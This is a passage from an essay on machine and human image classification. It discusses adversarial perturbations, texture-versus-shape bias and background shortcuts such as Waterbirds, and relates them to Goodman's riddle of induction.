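As a control, the researchers added the same perturbation upside down, which preserves its strength but breaks its connection with the picture. People made more mistakes when the perturbation was the right way up. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues reanalysed these data in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023) and estimated the increase at between 4 and 9 percentage points. The effect size (Cohen's *d*) was 0.66; researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

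A perturbation might cause mistakes merely by covering an important part of the animal. Veerabadran and colleagues found some support for this when they repeated the cat and dog test without a time limit. The participants, about 50 people, misclassified 13.5 per cent of the images with the original perturbation and 8.9 per cent of those with the upside-down one.

But Elsayed and colleagues included a condition that largely avoids this problem. For example, they would alter a photograph of an aeroplane towards "dog" and make people choose between "cat" and "dog". People chose the target class more often than chance for all three pairs of classes, which hiding parts of an aeroplane would not explain. The study is therefore good evidence that people use such features when they have little time. It does not show that people are unable to report them, because the changes were visible and the experiment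 did not measure awareness.

### Small changes and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues also ran experiments with no time limit and smaller changes, of up to 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps. People saw two versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a given object. In the most informative experiment, with 389 people, one version of an omelette photograph, for example, was altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks of trials people chose the version that looked more like a cat, and in others the version that looked more like a truck. Someone who always chose the sharper picture would be right on one question and wrong on the other.

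People's choices followed the perturbation about 56 per cent of the time on average, and 52 per cent of the time with the smallest changes (*d* = 0.18). The effects of the smallest changes were nearly the same size in two related experiments, with 389 and 396 people. A network not used to make the images followed the perturbation 85.3 per cent of the time. If people and the network guessed whenever the perturbation had no influence, the perturbation determined about 4 per cent of people's answers and 71 per cent of the network's.

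This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing that people use a feature they cannot report. Redgrave and Czajka's participants rarely noticed changes of up to 2 steps, and Veerabadran and colleagues found no sign that people responded more to the more noticeable perturbations. But these results come from different people looking at different images. Veerabadran and colleagues did not ask participants what they could see, and small differences may be easier to notice when two versions appear side by side.

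Perturbations from two different network designs influenced people's choices. Those choices matched the perturbation 51.5 per cent of the time when it came from a convolutional network and 52.5 per cent when it came from a self-attention network, which compares distant parts of an image directly. Because self-attention networks are less like the visual cortex than convolutional networks are, Veerabadran and colleagues attribute the response that people share with the networks to statistical patterns in natural images rather than to shared structure. When people chose directly between the two kinds of perturbation, they clearly favoured the self-attention perturbations, which contained more evidence of edges.

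### Perturbations made with robust networks

Perturbations from adversarially trained networks affect people far more strongly than those from ordinary networks. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed 119 people altered photographs, each for 200 milliseconds, and asked which of nine kinds of animal they saw. They made some perturbations with an ordinary ResNet-50 and others with adversarially trained versions of it. The same limits on Euclidean distance from the original photograph applied to both.

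At a distance of 30, perturbations from one of the robust networks changed about 90 per cent of people's answers. When the researchers targeted a particular animal, people named it 60 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent by chance. The ordinary network's perturbations had almost no effect. Varying the display time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference.

A distance of 30 is less than a quarter of the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs, but a change of that size, spread evenly over the image's 150,528 colour values, shifts each one by nearly 20 of the 255 steps. This is enough to give a frog something like a dog's face, and a person who then answers "dog" has arguably made no mistake. Elsayed and colleagues raise the same worry about any image that misleads people who have unlimited time, since people's labels can then no longer serve as the standard.

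The results with robust networks therefore concern features that people detect, use and can probably report, as in ordinary seeing. Changes of the size used with the ordinary network would usually be visible, so those results fit features that people detect but do not use.

Robust networks can also help people recognise things correctly. Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) used one in *L-WISE* to strengthen the features of an image's true class. When people saw photographs of animals for 17 milliseconds, their accuracy rose from 75 per cent on the originals to 84 per cent on the enhanced versions. Standard tools for improving contrast and lighting had no significant effect.

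The researchers then taught beginners to distinguish four species of moth. One group began with strongly enhanced photographs, and the enhancement faded during training. This group correctly identified 58 per cent of new, unaltered photographs, compared with 47 per cent for people who trained on ordinary photographs and 25 per cent for guessing. Part of the gain came from the easy-to-hard order, since a group that saw the enhanced photographs in shuffled order scored 53 per cent.

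For one species, the enhancement enlarged a distinctive spot on the wings. Beginners can see such a spot without knowing that it matters, so training can teach people to use a feature they detect but ignore. Beginners who learned from altered examples also projected what they had learned to unaltered ones, and did so more accurately than the control group.

*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) also found a difference between robust and ordinary networks, which it tested as models of the brain regions that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. Only the robust models responded in a brain-like way to perturbations too small for people to detect. Nobody yet knows how the brain responds to such perturbations, so this is evidence about the models and not about perception that people can't report.

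### How foreign the features are

If people respond even weakly to the patterns that fool ordinary networks, those patterns are less foreign to the human sense of similarity than Quine's contrast suggests. Agreement between people and networks would also be stronger evidence than agreement between two networks. Human vision differs more from these networks than they do from one another. It did not develop from photographs, so it is unlikely to share any bias the networks get from cameras or file formats.

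However, the small effect that Veerabadran and colleagues found has another possible explanation. People who thought one omelette looked more like a cat may have responded to a faint trace of ordinary cat features, the kind of leak that Goh measured, rather than to the non-robust pattern. Their preference for perturbations with more edges fits this explanation. The researchers also made their perturbations with several networks at once and required them to still work after rotation and resizing, which would tend to remove patterns peculiar to one network.

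Gaziv and colleagues used a single ordinary network and found almost no effect on people's choices. The two results are compatible, because a test in which people name one of nine animals could easily miss an influence that decides 4 per cent of choices between nearly identical pictures. To tell the explanations apart, researchers could measure how much each perturbation changes the output of a robust network, then check whether people still respond to the perturbations that barely change it.

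People also differ in how they read the same image. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) used networks to generate digits that people read in different ways, and collected 116,715 judgements of nearly 20,000 images from 246 participants. A pattern that means nothing to most people might therefore influence others, and an average close to chance could hide this.

Current evidence suggests that people share many of the features that robust networks use, so Quine's reason for trusting our inherited ways of sorting things also applies to those features. It does not apply to many of the features that ordinary networks use, because these have little or no measurable effect on people. Yet networks trained on apparently mislabelled images used features of this kind to classify new photographs correctly. People's insensitivity to these features is therefore a poor reason to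 call them unprojectible.

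## Texture and shape in object recognition

Unlike most of the features discussed so far, texture is easy for people to see and name. Wrinkled grey skin helps people recognise elephants, and stripes help them recognise zebras. Most photographs of elephants show both the skin and the outline, so a network that classified by skin would classify them in nearly the same way as one that classified by outline. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) separated the two cues in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* to see which one networks use.

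### A cat's outline with elephant skin

The researchers used *style transfer*, a technique that gives one picture the fine surface patterns of another while keeping its large-scale layout. They combined a photograph of a cat with a close-up of elephant skin to make a picture with a cat's outline and an elephant's surface. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labelled it "Indian elephant" with 63.9 per cent confidence. Its next two labels were a lemur and a black swan, and the three together left almost no confidence for any kind of cat.

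Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 such pictures from 160 objects and 48 textures in 16 categories, using only source images that all four of the networks they tested had recognised. For objects without a distinctive surface, such as bottles, the "texture" was a photograph of many bottles side by side. Ten people saw each picture for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons. Their instructions said that there was no right or wrong answer. The researchers then calculated

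shape preference = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 per cent of the time. The figure was lower for four convolutional networks, at 42.9 per cent for AlexNet, 31.2 per cent for GoogLeNet, 22.1 per cent for ResNet-50 and 17.2 per cent for VGG-16.

The researchers told another ten participants to ignore the shape and report the texture, but these participants still chose the shape about 70 per cent of the time. In a second control, the researchers cut silhouettes out of texture photographs instead of using style transfer, and the networks then showed a weaker preference for texture. The size of the preference therefore depends partly on how the images are made.

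### Training on pictures in the style of paintings

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that networks used texture because texture was enough to classify the images. Some earlier evidence came from BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 that can use only small patches of an image and cannot combine them into a larger shape. With patches 9 pixels wide, a BagNet included the correct ImageNet label in its top five predictions 70.0 per cent of the time.

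To make texture uninformative, the researchers redrew every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. A lemur, for example, kept its outline but might have the brushwork of a seascape. When trained and tested on these pictures, the same BagNet scored 10.0 per cent and an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 79.0 per cent. On the cat-and-elephant test, this ResNet-50 gave the shape's label 81 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for one trained on the original photographs. The reliance on texture therefore came largely from the training pictures rather than the architecture.

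Training on the stylised pictures also transferred better to ordinary photographs than the reverse. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs had a top-five accuracy of 16.4 per cent on the stylised ones, while one trained on the stylised pictures reached 82.6 per cent on ordinary photographs.

The table below compares four ways of training a ResNet-50. The corruption score averages the network's errors over 15 kinds of image damage, such as noise, blur and snow, so lower is better.

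| Training pictures | Accuracy on ImageNet (first guess) | Object detection score | Corruption score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.13% | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Stylised | 60.18% | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.59% | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both, then ordinary again | 76.72% | 75.1 | 73.8 |

Geirhos and colleagues concluded that a shape-based representation makes networks more robust. In their tests, the network trained only on stylised pictures did better than the ordinary one under almost every distortion except blurring. But on the wider set of corruptions in the table it did slightly worse overall, because it did better on noise but much worse on brightness changes and JPEG compression. The clear improvement came from training on both stylised and ordinary pictures, which may have helped by adding variety. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025)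 cites later research also suggesting that stylised training can improve robustness whether or not it increases the preference for shape.

### Objections to the forced choice

Burgert and colleagues object that testing a network on pictures with two conflicting cues does not show how much it relies on either cue in ordinary photographs. A network may follow the more conspicuous cue when the two conflict, yet classify well without it. The test also leaves out other cues, such as colour.

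Critics also object to the test pictures. Style transfer copies colour and small pieces of shape along with the texture, and it spreads the texture over both the object and the background. Convolutional networks add up evidence from all over an image, so the texture has an advantage simply because it covers more of the picture. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tested this by removing the texture from the background. That raised the shape preference of ordinary networks by about as much as stylised training had raised it on the original pictures.

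The human result has problems too. People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have encouraged them to go by shape. The textures were also hard to recognise. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures in such pictures. Agreement between their answers was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People may sometimes have chosen the cat because they could not recognise the texture. These faults probably exaggerate the difference between people and networks, though nobody has shown that they account for all of it.

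### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue in an ordinary photograph and measured how much accuracy fell. They cut the image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt an object's overall shape. A 6-by-6 grid also broke up local shapes such as an ear or a wheel. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but largely preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the image to greyscale.

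Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 photographs in 16 categories. This time, people chose from written names and could also answer "not clear". The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a share of accuracy on the unaltered ones. CLIP is a model trained to match images with their captions.

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
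|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 kept four fifths of its accuracy when texture was reduced, but little more than a quarter when local shape was disrupted. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training can greatly reduce this reliance. For 88 per cent of ImageNet's thousand classes, accuracy depended more on local shape than on texture.

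The comparison between the two cues is less reliable than it appears, because the treatments differed in strength. By the researchers' measurements, a nearly identical smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also adds a grid of false edges. When the researchers drew the edges from an 8-by-8 shuffle onto intact photographs, the basic ResNet-50's score fell to 54.0 per cent. The full shuffle lowered it to 6.9 per cent, so the false edges may explain a good part of the effect, but not all of it.

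The figures also support a weaker version of the original claim, that the basic ResNet-50 depends on texture more than people do. Reducing texture lowered people's accuracy by about 2 per cent and the network's by about 20 per cent. The network still depends more on local shape than on texture.

Some of the disagreement is about how to define texture and shape. Geirhos and colleagues counted a crowd of bottles as a texture, but a network that labels a cat made of bottles as "bottle" may have recognised the shape of a single bottle. A BagNet that uses patches 33 pixels wide might detect an eye or the rim of a wheel, which Burgert and colleagues would call local shape. Both groups found that networks rely more heavily on small-scale patterns than people do.

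### Preference and reliance

Suppression tests and conflict tests can give different results for the same network. Suppose a network adds up points for each label. In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the fur gives "cat" 3 points and the outline gives it 2, while chance resemblances give every other label 1 point. If someone removes the fur texture, "cat" still wins by 2 to 1. If someone disrupts the outline instead, "cat" wins by 3 to 1. The suppression test therefore indicates that the network can lose either cue and still label the photograph correctly. But when a picture combines a cat's outline with elephant skin, "elephant" always beats "cat" by 3 to 2, so the conflict test indicates a complete preference for texture.

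Now suppose some third label gets 4 points from chance resemblances. The network needs both cues to recognise a cat, because only their total of 5 exceeds 4. On a conflict picture it gives the third label, and the shape preference score excludes that answer.

Answers that match neither the shape nor the texture are common. Kim and colleagues found that networks allowed to choose from all thousand ImageNet labels named the shape in only 4 per cent of the original conflict pictures and the texture in 21 per cent. They also point out that a network scoring 8 per cent on shape and 2 per cent on texture has the same shape preference as one scoring 80 and 20. A rise in shape preference may therefore mean only that the network has become worse at recognising textures.

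Their alternative shows shapes and textures in separate images, using classes that people recognise easily by one or the other, such as hourglasses for shape and strawberries for texture. For each image they record the position *r* of the correct label in the network's ranking of all its labels. The network's sensitivity to a cue is the average of 1/*r*, so a correct first guess counts as 1 and a correct second guess as a half. Its preference for a cue is its sensitivity to that cue divided by the sum of both sensitivities.

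On this test, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the original pictures. Among 32 ResNet-50s trained in different ways, the more accurate ones tended to be more sensitive to both shape and texture. Adversarially trained networks had a much stronger shape preference than ordinary ones on the original test, but on the new test they were no more sensitive to shape or texture.

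Kim and colleagues defend their test partly on the grounds that its results match what they expected from each training method, which is weak support for a measuring instrument. The test also compares a network's success on hourglasses with its success on strawberries, so it measures what the network can recognise. That is reasonable to measure, but it is different from both preference under conflict and loss under suppression.

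A network may not project any single feature. One that adds up evidence has learned to combine features, such as an elephant's skin and its outline, rather than a rule that either feature alone makes something an elephant. Different tests bring out different parts of this combination.

### Models that combine vision and language

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, mostly choose shape over texture. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) gave many of them the original conflict pictures and a list of the 16 categories. Their shape preference ranged from 52.9 to 73.8 per cent, well above the ResNet-50's but below people's. More recently, *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reported that guiding an image network with language during training shifted its choices from texture towards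 shape, and Kim and colleagues found a consistent shape preference in CLIP-type models.

The wording of the prompt affected whether the model favoured shape or texture. Gavrikov and colleagues used one language model to search for prompts that would push another, InternVL-Chat 1.1, towards one cue or the other. Its preference for shape ranged from 49 to 72 per cent, while how often it named one of the two cues changed little. The image-processing part of such a model evidently passes on information about both. Yet the models that the researchers could examine assigned nearly all their confidence to one cue when they answered. In one model, the top two answers included both the shape and the texture only 17.7 per cent of the time. An answer of "elephant" is therefore poor evidence that the model failed to detect the cat.

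A model that favours shape when shape and texture conflict may still be poor at recognising shapes. *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (Eppel, Bismut and Strugatski, 2025) reports a test in which models saw an irregular shape and had to pick the one that matched it from three others. Gemini 1.5 Pro was right 98 per cent of the time when the shapes were plain white on black, even if they were rotated. When the textures of the shapes and backgrounds also varied, it was right 58 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 33 per cent, and people made almost no mistakes. Newer models may do better. Small networks trained specifically for the task solved it perfectly, so the larger models' difficulty came from what they had learned rather than from the task itself.

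In the study closest to Goodman's problem, *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) tested how people and models extend a new word. They showed an object with an invented name, then an altered version of it, and asked whether the name could apply to both. The objects included familiar things, hybrids such as a boar combined with a toaster, and things that resemble nothing real. Because the word had no past use, people and models had to rely on some prior sense of which similarities matter.

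Ratings from thirty people and five models agreed fairly well on which changes mattered most. Adding or removing parts and deforming the outline lowered the ratings most, while changes of texture mattered less. But the ratings differed on how far an object could change and still keep its name. On a scale from 1 to 7, people's average rating fell below 3 by the tenth step of deforming an object or removing its parts, while most models still gave between 4 and 6. One model, Qwen2-VL, gave a rating of 6 to 30 per cent of the pairs of entirely different objects it was shown. Two reasoners can therefore agree that shape matters more than texture and still project the same word to very different sets of things.

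### Medical and satellite images

Burgert and colleagues also applied their suppression method to other kinds of image. Because the collections differed in difficulty, they rescaled each result as

relative accuracy = (accuracy after suppression − chance) ÷ (original accuracy − chance)

A value of 1 means that removing the cue did no harm, and 0 means that the network was reduced to guessing.

On five collections of medical images, networks depended less on local shape than they did on ordinary photographs, and no single cue dominated across all five. Reducing texture lowered performance moderately on slides of tissue and blood cells but had little effect on photographs of retinas and skin. The most common trend was a strong dependence on colour, except on chest X-rays, which have no colour.

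Reducing texture substantially reduced performance on each of five collections of satellite and aerial images, and so did removing colour. Local shape mattered less than in ordinary photographs. This comparison is more convincing than the one between texture and shape within ordinary photographs, because it applies the same treatment to different kinds of image. Burgert and colleagues suggest that the categories explain the result, since repeated patterns define classes such as fields and residential areas better than outlines do.

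### Whether texture is grue-like

Texture predicates are well entrenched in Goodman's sense, because people have long made successful predictions from stripes, fur and bark. Someone who sees a patch of wrinkled grey skin through the trees can reasonably expect an elephant. The predicate "has elephant skin" also has no artificial exception like the one in "grue".

The comparison with grue fits the choice between cues better than it fits texture itself. Rules based on skin and on outline conflict over the picture of the cat, much as "green" and "grue" do over the first new emerald after *t*. But the new emerald will turn out to be green or blue, whereas no fact about the world determines whether a cat-shaped expanse of elephant skin is a cat. Gavrikov and colleagues remark that either label would be correct given only the information in the picture. A network that answers "elephant" therefore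 departs from human habit but does not make a false prediction, and the conflict pictures lack the clear right answer that Geirhos and colleagues later required of such tests.

Shape is not always a better basis for classification than texture. A bronze statue of an elephant has an elephant's outline but is not an elephant, and Quine's example of the whale shows that outline can be a poor guide to biological kind. People's preference for shape may reflect how they use names as much as how the world is divided.

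A rule based on texture can still be a shortcut in the sense used earlier if someone wants a classifier that works in snow or on grainy film, where fine surface detail disappears. Even good predicates have ordinary limits like this, as colour words do in the dark.

In satellite images, shape can be the shortcut and texture the more reliable cue. A network that learned from one region that farmland consists of neat rectangles would fail where fields follow the curves of a hillside, while a network that used the pattern of the crops might succeed. Burgert and colleagues' networks scored between 82 and 99 per cent on four of the five satellite collections, so the cues they used predict well there, but these scores do not show whether the same cues would work in another season. Within ImageNet, zebra, corn and stone wall were among the classes that depended unusually little on local shape. A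 general preference for shape would therefore be wrong for these classes, just as a general preference for texture would be wrong for hourglasses. Entrenchment can allow for this because it belongs to particular predicates, such as "striped like a zebra", and not to shape or texture as a whole.

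## Image backgrounds as cues to objects

The background is often a good cue to an animal because animals live in particular places, but it is riskier than texture because an animal keeps its skin when it leaves its usual surroundings. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) report in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* that a commercial recognition service labelled a photograph of a cow in a pasture "cow" with 99 per cent confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore".

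### Animals at new camera sites

Biologists use camera traps, which stay in one place and take pictures when they detect heat or movement. Each camera's pictures have nearly the same background, so a network can learn to recognise the site as well as the animal. If coyotes often pass one camera and opossums another, the rocks in the background are evidence of the species.

Beery and colleagues used 57,868 images of 15 classes of animal from 20 sites in the American Southwest. They trained a network on images from ten sites, then tested it on images taken at those sites on other days and on images from nine new sites. They ran the experiment with whole images and with images cropped to the animal.

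| Pictures | Errors at known sites | Errors at new sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% |

Errors more than doubled at the new sites, although these were in the same region and had a similar overall mix of species. More pictures from the same sites would probably not have helped much, since quadrupling the number of cropped training pictures per site raised accuracy at new sites only from 80.6 to 83.4 per cent.

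Cropping, which removes most of the background, cut the gap between known and new sites from 22 to 11 percentage points. This suggests that the network relied on the background. But errors on the cropped pictures still more than doubled from known to new sites, so other differences between sites, such as lighting and camera angle, probably matter too.

Animals at new sites were easier to locate than to identify, so Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) proposed running a general animal detector first, then a classifier trained on a small set of labelled pictures from the new region (*Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*).

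### Objects on other backgrounds

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, and edited them to isolate the effect of the background. In one version they removed the object and filled the gap with copies of a strip of the surrounding background. Networks trained only on backgrounds chose the right class about 40 to 50 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for guessing.

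The researchers also pasted objects onto new backgrounds. Pasting alone can cause mistakes, so they compared two kinds of pasted picture. One kind put the object on a background from another picture of the same class, such as a dog on the lawn from a different dog picture. The other kind used a background from a random class. The table shows the accuracy of two ResNet-50s.

| Test pictures | Trained on the nine classes | Trained on all of ImageNet |
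|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.3% | 96.2% |
| Background only | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| Object on a background of the same class | 89.9% | 82.3% |
| Object on a random background | 75.6% | 76.3% |

The last two rows show that a random background lowered the accuracy of the first network by 14.3 percentage points and that of the second by 6.0. Xiao and colleagues could not fully explain why the second network depended less on backgrounds. Training on more pictures or finer classes made little difference in their tests. Adversarial training did not help much either, which is unsurprising because the small pixel changes it guards against cannot remove a field. Grass is a shortcut but not a non-robust feature in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues.

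Two other figures from the study are less alarming than they sound. For 87.5 per cent of objects, the researchers found a background that made the network name the background's class instead, but this is a worst case, because they could search a large collection for the most misleading background. They also estimated that for about 35 per cent of images, networks need the background to classify the image correctly. But they counted every image that a network got right originally and wrong after they moved the object to a random background. Some of those mistakes may be due to the pasting, or to a misleading new background.

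A network trained on pictures of objects with random backgrounds was 17.3 percentage points more accurate on such pictures than one trained on the original images, but less accurate on ordinary photographs. Among networks trained on ImageNet, the more accurate ones tended to be better both at guessing the class from the background alone and at ignoring a misleading background.

### Waterbirds on land

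Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built a dataset called Waterbirds for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs, labelled them "waterbird" (gulls and mallards, for example) or "landbird", and pasted them onto pictures of water or forest. In the training set, they gave 95 per cent of each kind the matching background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land.

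A rule that used only the background would be right on 95 per cent of pictures with this mix, but wrong on every picture with one of the two rare pairings. Average accuracy hides such failures, because a network could misclassify every waterbird on land and lose only 1.2 percentage points.

Sagawa and colleagues therefore also reported accuracy on the worst of the four pairings of bird and background. They compared standard training, which minimises the average loss over all pictures, with a method called group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises

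max over groups *g* of (average loss on group *g*)

Each group is one pairing, so the 56 waterbirds on land can matter as much as the thousands of landbirds in forests.

| Training | Average accuracy | Worst pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 300 passes through the data | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Standard, one pass | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| Group DRO, 300 passes | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Group DRO, one pass | 93.2% | 86.0% |

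After one pass through the training pictures, the standard network behaved almost as if it used only the background. After 300 passes, it classified every training picture correctly, including those with rare pairings, but still misclassified 40 per cent of new pictures from the worst pairing. It had probably memorised many of the exceptions.

No emerald examined before *t* counts against "all emeralds are grue", but about 240 training pictures in Waterbirds contradicted the background rule. Such counterexamples don't help much if the learner can treat each one as a special case. The network could fit these pictures one by one and still rely largely on the background for new pictures, much as Nakkiran's network made exceptions for mislabelled squares.

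### Retraining the last layer

A network that fails on waterbirds on land might never have learned to recognise the birds, or it might recognise them but give the background too much weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, devised a way to tell these two cases apart. They trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds in the usual way, then kept the earlier layers fixed and replaced the last one, which sets how much weight each feature gets. They trained the new layer on a small set with equal numbers of all four pairings of bird and background.

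Accuracy on the worst pairing rose from 74.9 to 92.9 per cent. Average accuracy fell from 98.1 to 94.2 per cent, because the common pairings, where the background helps, count most in the average.

In a more extreme test, the training set contained no rare pairings, so bird and background predicted the label equally well. The network scored only 38.4 per cent on the worst pairing. But with the test backgrounds replaced by plain grey, it scored 94 per cent on the worse of the two kinds of bird, almost the same as a network trained on balanced data.

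Suppose a waterbird adds 1 point to the score for "waterbird" and a landbird subtracts 1, while water adds 2 points and land subtracts 2. A waterbird on land scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the network labels it a landbird. On a grey background, the same bird scores 1 and gets the right label. In a balanced set, the background is uncorrelated with the label, so a new last layer trained on that set learns to give the background little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues found that real scores on Waterbirds are close to such a sum.

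These networks had already trained on ImageNet, which includes dozens of kinds of bird, so they didn't have to learn everything about birds from Waterbirds. The researchers therefore trained other networks from scratch on pictures with a simple handwritten digit in the top half and something harder in the bottom half. When the top digit always matched the label, the networks' predictions ignored the bottom half and scored 0 per cent on the worst pairing. A new last layer could still recover the answer from the bottom half when that half showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but it did less well when that half showed a car or truck. This suggests that networks often, but not always, learn a feature that their predictions ignore.

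In Goodman's riddle, someone who understands both "green" and "grue" must still choose which to project. Similarly, the network in the extreme test could detect both waterbirds and water, and both fitted all its training data. It went wrong because it relied on the less suitable feature, although it had also learned the better one. A mistake on an unusual picture is therefore weak evidence that a network has failed to learn the right feature.

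But retraining the last layer doesn't show how to choose between bird and background before the decisive evidence arrives. The balanced set supplies that evidence by including waterbirds on land, which correspond to emeralds from after *t* in Goodman's riddle. People labelled these images after deciding that the bird should determine the label. If they had labelled the scenery instead, the same method could have produced a good classifier of scenery. Kirichenko and colleagues got similar results when they used the method to predict the background.

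### Background reliance in current models

Larger training sets have not removed the problem. CLIP and SigLIP 2 were trained on huge collections of captioned images and can classify a picture by comparing it with written descriptions. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) tested both on Waterbirds without further training. CLIP scored 74.5 per cent on average and 51.3 per cent on the worst pairing of bird and background, while SigLIP 2 scored 72.4 and 50.9 per cent.

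Some of these errors may have little to do with backgrounds, since a model might not reliably distinguish waterbirds from other birds. Comparing the same birds on both backgrounds avoids this problem. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports an earlier test of another version of CLIP, which classified waterbirds with 88.3 per cent accuracy on water and 70.1 per cent on land.

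Zaazou and Thomas also trained models to represent an object the same way whatever background it was pasted onto. A classifier built on such a model scored over 90 per cent on the pairing of object and background it handled worst, even when its own training pictures included no rare pairings. Retraining the last layer cannot help then, because it needs examples of the rare pairings. But the new method also depends on a human choice, since someone must decide which part of each picture is the object.

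Tests on unedited photographs are less conclusive. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, found that one CLIP model recognised 97.62 per cent of polar bears on snow but only 70.91 per cent on grass. Across 45 kinds of animal, 21 CLIP models were about 9 to 30 percentage points less accurate on less common backgrounds than on common ones. Larger models and models trained on more carefully selected data generally did better, but adding data alone did not reliably help.

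Wang and colleagues chose the animals and backgrounds on which one CLIP model showed a clear drop, which exaggerates the effect, especially for that model. Photographs of polar bears on grass may also differ from those on snow in other ways, such as pose or distance. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) found that isolating the animals from their backgrounds hardly changed the gaps of about 10 and 6 per cent for two of the CLIP models, so background alone cannot explain those gaps.

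Bersch, Tran and Roig ran the broadest recent test in *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026). They pasted objects into 1,137 scenes and ranked each combination by how similar the pasted object was to the original one. All 35 models tested, including CLIP, became less accurate as similarity decreased, losing about 9 to 19 percentage points between the most and least similar combinations. The similarity measure came from image classifiers, and distances based on a hierarchy of word meanings gave a different pattern. The steady decline therefore depends partly on using a classifier-based measure, which need not match human judgments of similarity.

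Bersch and colleagues also examined a vision transformer, which divides an image into small patches. In some of its errors, many patches still indicated the right object, and a method that used this information raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points. This resembles the Waterbirds result. But in most of the extra errors on distant combinations, few patches indicated the object, so the weight given to a feature the network had already detected does not fully explain them.

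Models that answer questions about images can also follow misleading cues. For example, an umbrella might lead a model to say it is raining on a sunny day. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 such cases from real images, then generated new pictures with the same cues. OpenAI's o3 answered 50.0 per cent of questions about the generated pictures correctly, compared with 85.5 per cent of ordinary questions. The researchers chose the cues using errors by other models, so this comparison is fairer to o3 than to those models. However, backgrounds were only one of six types of cue, and models released since may do better.

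Warning GPT-4o about misleading cues raised its accuracy on the original 124 cases from 16 to 42 per cent, although that was still only about as good as guessing. The model could evidently make better use of some of these images than it had without the warning.

### Habitat as evidence and as a rule

There is a good case for using the background to identify an object, since cows, for example, do tend to live on grass. Xiao and colleagues note that human vision also uses context, which may be necessary when an object is blurred. A birdwatcher who sees a distant shape on a lake is right to think of a duck before a pigeon.

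In the Waterbirds training set, a given waterbird is 19 times as likely as a given landbird to appear on water (95 per cent against 5). Ignoring such strong evidence would be irrational when classifying more pictures from the same source. Suppose the bird's appearance alone gives the right answer 92 to 95 per cent of the time, roughly as for networks trained on balanced data, and the strength of this evidence follows a bell curve. If we ignore that landbirds are more common, a reasoner who combined both cues perfectly would be right about 98 per cent of the time overall, but only 64 to 77 per cent of the time on waterbirds on land and landbirds on water.

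The fully trained standard networks came close to this. They averaged 97.3 and 98.1 per cent in the two studies, and scored 60.0 and 74.9 per cent on the worst pairing. Many errors on rare pairings are compatible with sensible use of the training data, though these scores don't show that the networks weighed the evidence as the ideal reasoner would. The network trained for only one pass clearly relied on the background far too much.

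The argument against relying on backgrounds is that a cow on a beach is still a cow. "Cows here usually stand on grass" is a projectible generalisation within farming country, but "Any large animal on grass is a cow" is false, because horses stand on grass too. A person can accept the first hypothesis and reject the second, and will recognise a clearly visible cow wherever it stands. A classifier that adds up points doesn't separate what is usually found in a scene from what makes something a cow, so a strong enough background can outweigh a clear view of the animal.

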